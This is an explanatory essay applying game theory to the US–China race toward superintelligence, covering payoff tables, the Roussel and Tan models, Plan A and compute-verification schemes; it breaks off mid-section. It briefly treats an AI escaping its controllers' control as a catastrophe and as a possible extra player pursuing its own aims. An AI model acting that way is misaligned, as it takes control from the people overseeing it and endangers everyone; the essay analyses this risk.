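# Would superintelligent AI produce a stable equilibrium among those who control it?

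## Equilibrium, stability and the contest for control of AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. A controller is a state, company, group or person able to direct what a powerful AI system does. If there are several controllers, or several parties trying to become one, the best move for each depends on what the others do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first set it out in general form in 1944. Within a few years, mathematicians at RAND, an American research corporation, were applying it to military strategy, and a growing literature now applies it to the race for advanced AI. Much of this work is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks. AGI requires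 less capability than superintelligence, but the strategic problem is much the same.

The central idea of game theory is equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Among controllers of superintelligent AI, an equilibrium might be a shared pause, a standoff maintained by threats, a treaty, or the unchallenged rule of one party. Some of these could last for centuries and others for a week, so knowing that an outcome is an equilibrium is not enough to predict how long it will last.

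### Who plays, and for what

Most formal models have two players, usually the United States and China, which the modellers know is a simplification. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives, before reducing them to a choice between two countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same reduction and notes that it omits domestic politics, where the best move for a government that faces an election every four years may be a bad one for the country. Control may also be contested within a single AI project, where a board, a chief executive and a security service may each want the final say over the finished system.

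An AI system that does what its controller directs is a tool of that player, but one that pursues its own aims beyond anyone's control is another player. Both of the models just mentioned leave out this additional player and treat loss of control as an outcome that harms everyone. This simplification is convenient, and harmless for some questions, but it means that neither model can represent a bargain with an AI.

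According to Abraham and colleagues, the rewards of arriving first are influence over standards, new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The largest conceivable prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overcome all opposition. Whether AI could provide one is disputed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge AI-driven economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The defender has decoys, randomisation and alternative means of delivery, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack.

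### One table, several games

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to act. A payoff is a number for how much the player values an outcome. In the simplest contest over AI, two players, A and B, each decide once and at the same time whether to pause or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

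| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| A races | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everything turns on *t*, the payoff to a lone racer.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. We can find one by checking in each cell whether either player would rather have moved differently. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Mutual racing is not Pareto-optimal for any value of *t*, because both players prefer 3 to 1. Pareto optimality is a low standard, though, since if *t* is 4, the cell in which A gets 4 and B gets nothing meets it too.

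When *t* = 4, the table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives each of them 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both paused. Talking beforehand does not help, because each player gets 1 more by racing than by pausing, whether or not the other keeps a promise to pause.

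Players don't have to be selfish to end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* entry describes two saints, one devoted to the hungry children of Calcutta and the other to those of Bogotá, who face this dilemma over which city an aid agency should fund. Two controllers of AI who each want only the good of humanity could face it too, if they disagree about what that good is.

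Now set *t* = 2. If B pauses, A does best by pausing, with 3 against 2. If B races, A still does best by racing. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the outcome turns on what each player expects of the other. This is a trust game, also known as a stag hunt. The second name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) entry explains, comes from a fable drawn from Rousseau: two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. (Economists also use "trust game" for a different game, in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice.)

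A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pause. Let *q* be the probability that A assigns to B's pausing. Pausing then brings A an average of 3*q*, and racing brings 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is at least as good when 3*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, which means *q* ≥ 1/2. For other values of *t* below 3, the threshold is 1/(4 − *t*), so the required confidence is two thirds at *t* = 2.5 and about 91% at *t* = 2.9. The trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only at *t* = 3, but the required confidence rises gradually before then, so a trust game with *t* just below 3 is nearly as hard to play well as a prisoner's dilemma.

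People disagree about whether the AI race more closely resembles a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for the trust game because a race to superintelligence would raise the racers' own risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to democracy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, points out that how terrible losing would be does not affect which game it is, a point many participants in the debate miss. In the table, the game depends on how *t* compares with 3, not on the lone pauser's payoff of 0. But a greater fear of losing does raise the amount of trust the players need. If the lone pauser's payoff falls from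 0 to −2 and *t* stays at 2, pausing requires 75% confidence that the other side will pause, up from 50%.

Chicken is a game in which each player wants the other to yield and the worst outcome is that neither does. It would arise here if a race between two sides were so dangerous that each would rather let the other win than race against it, but would still most like to win unopposed. If neither side randomises, the game has two equilibria. In each, one side races and the other pauses, and each side prefers the one in which it races. Both therefore have a motive to look reckless, unless a signal that both can see assigns the roles (a correlated equilibrium).

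### What Nash proved

Nash (1950) showed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may randomise. The proof maps each combination of strategies to the combinations that "counter" it, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies in the original combination. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists.

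Some games have an equilibrium only if the players can randomise. When a fugitive must choose one of three bridges to cross and a pursuer must choose one to guard, each does worse by being predictable, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with particular probabilities. An inspector deciding which data centres to visit and a state deciding where to hide a forbidden one would be in a similar position.

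The theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, and it need not be unique. Nash remarked that different equilibria can give the players different payoffs, except in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. When a game has several equilibria, the theorem does not determine which one the players will reach, a question known as the problem of equilibrium selection.

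An equilibrium also need not last. With *t* = 2 the table has a third equilibrium, in which each player pauses with probability one half and receives 1.5 on average. At exactly those odds, neither player can gain by changing. But if A comes to think that B's chance of pausing is 51%, A should pause outright, and at 49% A should race, so almost any disturbance would end this equilibrium. Economists mostly treat equilibrium as a tool for analysing a situation and do not expect to find one undisturbed in the world.

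### Five tests of stability

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control equilibrium in a tight race to superintelligence "seems extremely unstable", because parties would have an incentive to break out and would fear that others will act on it. If the incentive is real, restraint was never an equilibrium, whereas the fear could end restraint even if it was one. "Stable" can refer to at least five different properties, and an arrangement can have some of them without the others.

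In a stable arrangement, at a minimum, no player should gain by leaving unilaterally. This is Nash's condition, and mutual pausing meets it at *t* = 2 but fails it at *t* = 4. When players move in sequence, a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that the threatener would not want to carry out, because a threat that works is never tested. A stricter condition, subgame perfection, requires that each player's plan still be worth following at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

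People also blunder and misread each other. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, objects that Nash's concept does not tolerate faulty or unexpected behaviour. Reinhard Selten had proposed one repair in 1975, the "trembling hand", under which players allow for a small chance that an intended move goes wrong. For the table, the test of mistakes and lost trust is how much doubt about the other side mutual pausing can withstand. Mutual pausing is an equilibrium at both *t* = 2 and *t* = 2.9, but it withstands doubt of up to 50% in the first case and only about 9% in the second, where a single ambiguous satellite photograph might be enough to end it.

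Even when no party would leave an arrangement on its own, several may be tempted to leave together. Two states could drop out of a three-way treaty and pool their computing power, or a company could side with a faction in its own government. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) gives a strict test of stability, under which no group up to a given size can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. The coalition-proof equilibrium is a milder test, suited to players who can talk but cannot make binding commitments, and it counts only joint deviations that would themselves be stable. Joint deviation can help the players in the trust game, where mutual racing fails the milder test because they could agree to pause and would then have no reason to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing passes because the players would break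 any agreement to pause.

The fourth hazard is a shift in power over time. If *t* is 2 this year and better AI raises it to 4 next year, a pause collapses even if no one has misread anything, and a player who sees this coming has a reason to race now. Repetition normally helps. Suppose *t* = 4 and the players meet in repeated rounds. Each pauses as long as the other does, and races for ever after a breach. Cheating gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, the expected number of later rounds is *d*/(1 − *d*), and the promise to pause holds as long as *d* is at least one third. But AGI, as Abraham and colleagues stress, is a one-time event that ends the game, and *d* falls as it approaches. If both sides can foresee a date after which *d* will stay below one third, the promise fails on that date, so it also fails in the round before, and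 so on back to the present.

The last case is a crisis in which there is an advantage to striking first. Hobbes described the mechanism in the seventeenth century: I fear that you may attack, you know that I fear it, and each of us has reason to strike first although neither wanted a fight. Suppose that peace is worth 3 to each side, striking first 2, and being struck −10. Both prefer peace, but waiting is worth 3 − 13*p* if *p* is the chance of being struck, so a player should attack as soon as *p* exceeds one in thirteen. Karl Mueller, a contributor alongside Kreps and colleagues, notes that even if a disarming first strike with AI is a technical fantasy, the fear that a rival is close to one could still bring on a preventive attack. So even if Fearon is right about what AI can do to nuclear forces, that would offer little reassurance in a crisis.

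### What superintelligence might change

None of this is specific to AI, but superintelligence might change the numbers. Five of its possible effects matter for the cases that follow.

The most obvious factor is the size of the prize. A decisive strategic advantage would raise *t* and lower the lone pauser's payoff, and both changes weaken the incentive for restraint.

Shared danger, by contrast, can make pausing more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma with *t* = 4, the risk that a hurried system escapes control can be modelled as a penalty *c* subtracted from both players' payoffs whenever either player races. Once *c* exceeds 1, a player does worse by racing against a pauser than by pausing too. The game becomes a trust game, in which a player needs confidence of at least 1/*c* that the other will pause before pausing is the better choice. That threshold is 50% at *c* = 2 and 25% at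 *c* = 4. However large *c* is, racing remains the best reply to a racer, because the danger is already present. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only if a second racer adds enough danger.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of the race to AGI. Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main hazard is a long period before AGI in which states guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that haste makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Their views are partly compatible, because Kreps is worried about lost trust and Brundage about the size of *c*, and a faster race could easily improve trust while worsening *c*. It would also leave less time to correct a false alarm.

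How high a value of *q* is justified depends on what players can observe. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike, so checking on a rival would require access to its economic and military secrets. Poor visibility also weakens threats to punish cheating, since players can't punish breaches they don't detect.

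Finally, the equilibrium may depend on whether players can make credible commitments, which are promises or threats that others believe because the player is bound to carry them out or will want to. The standard example is Cortés, who is supposed to have burned his ships in view of the Aztecs after landing in Mexico, so that his soldiers could not retreat and the enemy knew it. States have few ways to bind themselves like this, and their promises about future weapons are notoriously weak. A controller whose decisions run through software might be able to show a rival exactly what that software will do, which would turn some prisoner's dilemmas into games with better equilibria. But the software might also find moves that no one had considered, and an equilibrium worked out without those moves might not hold.

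## Two states that can race or pause

In the table used so far, the lone racer's payoff *t* could be any number. Roussel and colleagues calculate it using a model in which two states each decide once whether to pause work on superintelligence or race for it. They conclude that self-interest alone can lead both to pause, if both think that losing control of the AI would be bad enough. Much of this result depends on what "pause" stands for, so this section shows the short arithmetic in full.

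### The model

The capability gap, Δ, is the front-runner's lead over the other state (the laggard) in computing power, research progress and wealth. It is 0 in an even race. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing at *W* = 1 and as much as the winner at *W* = 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. The uncertainty, σ, is how much luck affects who wins. The chance that a winning state keeps control of its AI is *s*. Roussel and colleagues set *s* at 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, basing the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.

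A state's expected payoff is then

*P* × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *P*) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *P* is its chance of winning and *r* is the rival's safety level. The first half covers the case in which the state wins, and the second the case in which its rival does. The chance of winning depends on the state's effective lead, *x*:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*/σ))

When both states make the same choice, *x* is Δ for the front-runner and −Δ for the laggard. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state adds 0.15 to its lead, the same amount it gives up in safety, and the pausing state falls back by 0.15.

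Each state has two thresholds. Write *P*₀ for its chance of winning when both choose alike, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, with *s* = 0.85. The state will pause against a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*₀)(1 − e^(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

and will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(1 − *P*₀)(e^*B* − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues call the first the cooperation threshold and the second the unilateral break threshold.

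### An even race

If two equally capable states both pause, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 68%, but each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average, so its expected payoff is 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This exceeds 0.5 if *C* is below about 0.76.

If the rival races, a state that pauses still wins 32% of the time, but it suffers the catastrophe if the rival wins and loses control. Its expected payoff is therefore 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15*C*. If it races too, its expected payoff is 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better until *C* reaches about 2.16.

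Below 0.76, then, racing is the only equilibrium, and because both states would prefer a mutual pause, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.76 and 2.16 it is a trust game with two equilibria. Above 2.16 each state does best by pausing whatever the other does. At *C* = 1, in the trust region, the payoffs are these:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.48 |
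| A races | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.28 |

Here a state should pause only if it is about 70% confident that the other will. At *C* = 1.5 it needs about 30%.

These values of *C* are lower than they may seem. With *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0, so *C* = 1 means catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that considers human extinction far worse than foreign domination would have a *C* well above 2. A government that considers them about equally bad has a *C* near 0 and will race. That case needs a separate model.

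### When one state leads

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption both states race, in Safe Harmony both pause, and Trust is the trust game. In the fourth, Subversion, which arises only when one state is ahead, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The front-runner would probably win anyway, so it gains little by racing, while the laggard has few other ways to catch up.

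With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2 as before, their formulas give these thresholds for three sizes of lead:

| Front-runner's chance of winning if both choose alike | Mutual pausing is an equilibrium if *C* is at least | Mutual racing is an equilibrium if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 64% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 73% | 1.57 | 0.70 |

In the last row, neither mutual pausing nor mutual racing is an equilibrium when *C* is between 0.70 and 1.57. This case is Subversion. Below 0.70 both states race, but this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the front-runner would pause if the laggard did and races only because the laggard will race.

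The table also shows that as the lead shrinks, a smaller *C* is enough to sustain a mutual pause, but a larger *C* is needed to rule out a mutual race. This partly supports both sides of a disagreement about close races. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two powers are, because it preserves the existing balance, while Roussel and colleagues associate near-parity with the strongest temptation to sprint. Equal rivals can settle into either a pause or a race, so their expectations of each other matter more than those of unequal rivals.

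### Why certainty encourages racing

Halving σ to 0.1 raises the thresholds for an even race from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 1.59 and 8.86. Racing still adds 0.15 to a state's effective lead, but luck matters less, so a lone racer's chance of winning is 82% instead of 68%. The risk of catastrophe that comes with a win is 15% in both cases, so racing becomes more attractive. At σ = 0.5, racing alone raises the chance of winning to only 57%, and it isn't worthwhile even if *C* is 0, because a racer that loses control forfeits its prize.

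In Roussel and colleagues' formula, σ measures how unpredictable the winner is. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formula doesn't quite capture that. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so somebody always succeeds. Real doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would also lower the value of racing, but through a different term.

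*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, found a similar result in the model on which Roussel and colleagues based theirs. In the earlier model, competing developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed, on a continuous scale, and knowing more about rivals' progress can raise the danger. A developer that knows a rival is a step behind may conclude that skipping a test would change who wins, which it couldn't tell without seeing the rival's progress. Roussel and colleagues added the choice between racing and pausing outright, and they let catastrophe count for more than victory. Those changes produce the Trust and Subversion worlds, which the older model lacks.

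### A pause that still has a winner

The model's oddest feature is that one state still wins the race when both pause. Pausing here means developing superintelligence more slowly but with perfect safety, which is careful development rather than the moratorium in the paper's title.

The results change a good deal if a pause is a real halt, so that nobody builds superintelligence when both states pause. If each state values that outcome at 0.5 (the same as a mutual pause in the even race) and a state racing against a halted rival is certain to win, a lone racer expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium only if *C* is at least 2.33, up from 0.76. Against a racing rival, a halted state gets −0.15*C* and a racing one gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so racing is better however large *C* is. Safe Harmony therefore disappears, and a mutual halt can be at most one of two equilibria. *The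 AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also treats a pause as a real halt. On its assumptions, a 15% risk deters a lone builder only if doom is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, both measured relative to the present.

The results also depend on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues defend that figure with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but they also note that median forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5%. If racing brought the same gain in speed at a 5% risk, the lower threshold for the even race would rise from 0.76 to about 4.3. If the risk were above 26%, racing against an equal that pauses would not be worthwhile at any *C*. They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because public concern about AI is rising, but this depends on what people are concerned about. Polls on how likely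 a disaster is bear on *s*, which the model holds fixed, and are little evidence about *C*.

They also assume that both states know *C* and agree on it. Suppose two equal states disagree, with one putting *C* at 3 and the other at 0.5. At σ = 0.2, the first will pause and the second will race, each regardless of what the other does. The result looks like Subversion, although neither state has a lead.

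The authors list other simplifications, including that the game has two players and one move. They expect more players to shrink the region in which a moratorium is rational. They suggest that with several moves, a state might pause until extra safety is worth less to it than getting in ahead of its opponent. Root built a repeated version of the contest and found that repetition made matters worse, as did the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Root found conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control.

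### Other arguments about the same race

The RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon combines the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game in one framework. It also includes the returns on investment that a state gets before anyone reaches superintelligence, which Roussel and colleagues leave out. AI that falls short of superintelligence still earns money and has military uses. A state that pauses gives up these benefits every year, even if nobody ever wins the race, so racing is more tempting.

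Katzke and Futerman argue against racing because, if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, the losing side has every reason to attack before the winner finishes. In the model, the prize *W* and the cost of racing therefore rise together, so an advocate of racing can't assume a high *W* and a low cost. Assuming a modest prize doesn't help the case for racing either. At σ = 0.1, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 cuts the thresholds for an even race from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 0.81 and 5.91. This seems to me the stronger half of the case for restraint, though the threat of attack will do less to deter a state that thinks it can race unnoticed.

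Two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026), make the boldest claim for restraint. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026) adds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint in a trust game depends on each side being confident enough that the other is also constrained. Martin and Kelly address that confidence in their second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier* (2026), where they argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

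### What would hold a pause in place

In a trust game, a treaty needs no punishments, because inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection helps only if a state loses something by getting caught.

A pause can hold without a special penalty for cheating. The even race with σ = 0.2 is a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is 0.5. A mutual pause is then worth 0.5 to each state, racing alone 0.53 and mutual racing 0.35. If the only response to a detected breach is that the other state starts racing too, on level terms, a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. With σ = 0.1 the figure is 47%, and for a real halt it is 65%. These detection rates would be hard for an intelligence agency to achieve, but they are far from certainty. They also assume that the breach is detected before the cheating state has an unbeatable lead.

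People disagree about whether inspectors could do this. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, is more hopeful, even though it deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions. They think states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built devices. Sacks may be right that states can't verify agreements today, but this is partly because nobody has installed those devices yet.

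The basic task is to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or only running an approved one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one method, in which taps on the network cables record the data that enters and leaves the machines. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it can't alter them later. Inspectors then pick records at random, and a computer with no outside connection repeats the calculations to check whether the approved model produces the recorded output. Sampling keeps the amount of recalculation small. If inspectors check one record in a thousand, an operator that falsifies 5,000 records has less than a 1% chance that none of them will be checked.

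A cruder method is to limit how fast the machines can communicate. Training spreads one model over many racks of chips, which must keep exchanging updates, while answering users' questions requires far less traffic. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. But researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, and it is unclear how well these would work at the largest scale.

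In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on the history of nuclear inspections to warn against designing everything around the worst case, and urges governments to prepare the technical work before the politics look promising. The detection figures above support the first point. An inspection system that catches half of all serious breaches in time could be well worth having.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a verified slowdown is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 in its year-by-year scenario *AI 2040*. The group recommends the plan but does not expect it to happen. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until about 2040. AI keeps improving under a ceiling that both countries raise together, then stops improving for some years at the level of the best human experts while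 AI systems at that level work on making more powerful ones safe. The plan is much closer to the careful development in Roussel and colleagues' model than to a halt.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the verification scheme in *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few factories can make them. The countries would trace existing chips through sales records and the power consumption of large data centres, and move them to sites that auditors from both countries can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips.

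A state that cheats with only the missing 1.5% of its computing power doesn't get the speed advantage that makes racing attractive in the model, and would probably be slower than the open projects it is trying to beat. The group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly algorithms improve, and it is one reason the plan has to finish by about 2040.

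Plan A also requires AI companies to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios that they should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*). The finding of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a reason for caution here, because openness would show each country exactly how close its rival is. The plan's answer is that companies can't keep a discovery to themselves if they have to publish it, so they have less to gain from racing ahead. That works while the deal lasts, but if it collapses, everyone will know how to build the most advanced systems, including whoever has been hiding chips.

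A collapse would also be dangerous because years of chip production would leave both countries able to race much faster than before the deal. The AI Futures Project therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the computing power that the other has built since the deal began, for example by using remote switches or placing new data centres in third countries. If this worked, breaking the deal would return both sides roughly to where they started, so neither could use the pause to prepare for a faster race. A drawback is that the peace would depend partly on a threat of sabotage.

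The hardest objection, which Friedman raises in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that the terms most attractive to Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept permanent second place, and thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

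In Roussel and colleagues' model, front-runners pause readily because a mutual pause leaves their lead intact. Plan A would erase that lead. By their formula, with *W* = 1, a laggard always prefers an enforced tie to a mutual race, as Alexander supposes China would. A front-runner that would win 73% of the time prefers the tie only if *C* is above about 0.81, and one that would win 90% of the time needs a *C* of about 1.8. So the leader has to fear disaster more than the laggard does, and its fear has to grow with its lead. That is possible, since a *C* of 1.8 is modest for anyone who takes extinction seriously. But Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and a president who thinks that way is unlikely to trade a lead for a tie.

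The deal in Plan A would also have to last something like eleven years. Alexander notes that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades before they lapsed in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that anything like Plan A happens at between 5% and 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even if it does, the risk of total catastrophe would be around 15%.

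Better technology would eventually make inspections ineffective in any case. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous system, counting the chips in large data centres will no longer reveal who is racing. A country that foresees this has a reason to start hiding equipment early. The hope behind the plan is that the safety problem will be solved before then. If it isn't, the two countries will be back in the original game, each less able to see what the other is doing.

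## A race in which shared catastrophe does not deter

In the models of the last section, two states decide whether to enter a race. David Tan's model, published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, starts later, when two states are already racing and each must decide when to deploy AGI. Tan reaches the much bleaker conclusion that rational states will deploy a system they expect to do them more harm than good, and that making the possible catastrophe worse does not deter them.

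Tan asks why the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of extinction. In real options theory, an investment is a right that its owner can use now or later, and waiting is usually better when the value of a project is very uncertain. Tan argues that waiting loses its value when a rival can deploy first and any disaster would hit both sides.

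### How the cost of ruin cancels

Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the AI does what its makers intend. If it doesn't, each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it *D*. The state that comes second receives a share *S* of the prize. The first to deploy, the leader, can expect

*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

and the other state, the follower, can expect

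*F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The follower did not deploy the system that went wrong, but it suffers the catastrophe all the same. A state would rather lead than follow if *L* is greater than *F*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*L* − *F* = (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*.

The term (1 − π)*D* drops out because it is the same in both lines, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. As long as *S* is below one half, a state will deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large *D* is. Tan mostly sets *S* to 0, assuming that the winner of this race takes everything, so the threshold becomes *I*/π.

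Suppose that π is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 50. Deploying beats coming second once the prize exceeds 1/0.8, or 1.25. But deploying has a positive expected value only if 0.8*V* − 10 − 1 is above 0, which requires a prize of more than 13.75. Between 1.25 and 13.75 lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where each state prefers deploying to letting its rival deploy, although it expects to lose by it. Here are the expected payoffs at a prize of 5, for three sizes of catastrophe:

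| Cost of ruin, *D* | Deploying first | Coming second | Gain from being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| 50 | −7 | −10 | 3 |
| 500 | −97 | −100 | 3 |

When the severity of the catastrophe, *D*, is 500, a state breaks even only at a prize of 126.25, but it prefers to lead from 1.25 upwards. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region, the range of prizes at which a state prefers to lead even though it doesn't break even.

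This result doesn't require states to have a great fear of losing. In Tan's equations, a state whose rival succeeds with a safe system gets 0, the same as if nobody had built one. If it gets −*K* instead, its threshold falls by *K*, so in the example a *K* of 1.25 is enough to make it deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan assumes that governments regard defeat as worse than a high risk of catastrophe, which would strengthen the result.

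### Why nuclear weapons deter

Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff, in which each side can strike back after an attack. π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and *D* is the harm from retaliation if the strike fails. Holding fire keeps the peace, which Tan values at 0, so a state should attack only if π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* is above 0.

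This is the break-even condition from the AI example, so the same numbers give a threshold of 13.75 at *D* = 50 and 126.25 at *D* = 500. A secure second strike also makes π small. At π = 0.1 and *D* = 50, the threshold is 460. The cost of ruin deters here because a state can avoid ruin by waiting.

The comparison is a little unfair, though. Either catastrophe would ruin both sides, so the two cases differ in how the rival responds to restraint, and Tan's model assumes that response from the start. It assumes that a nuclear rival will hold its fire if you do, and that an AI rival will deploy if you don't. The assumptions differ because retaliation restrains the nuclear rival too, while Tan sees nothing that would restrain the AI one.

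### When waiting makes a difference

*D* cancels out only if waiting leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Suppose that when a state waits, its rival goes ahead with a success probability of 0.9 rather than 0.8. The expected loss from coming second is then 0.1 × 50, or 5. A state should deploy only if 0.8*V* − 11 is greater than −5, so the threshold for *V* rises from 1.25 to 7.5. The threshold now also depends on *D*, and doubling *D* to 100 raises it to 13.75.

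Tan's own assumptions make such an improvement plausible. The success probability in the model is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate at which that research raises the chance of success. If five years of research gives a 0.8 chance of success, a little over seven years gives 0.9. So if one state's restraint lets the other spend two more years on research, the risk of failure roughly halves. Tan rules this out by comparing leading and following at the same moment, as if the rival would deploy the instant a state held back. Tan leaves the best time to deploy, and the value of being able to wait, to later work.

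The same arithmetic can also make a race worse. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a state has to deploy if it thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If a state puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.78, the premium is 0.02 × 50, which is enough to cover the cost of deploying. A larger *D* then speeds the race up. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the shortcomings of those who would otherwise build it. All three can act on the belief that they are the safest, even though they can't all be right.

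A larger gap in the model is the outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan's follower is by definition a state whose rival has gone ahead. Suppose that the prize is 5, that two states which both hold off get 0 each, and that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, −7 |
| A deploys | −7, −10 | −8.5, −8.5 |

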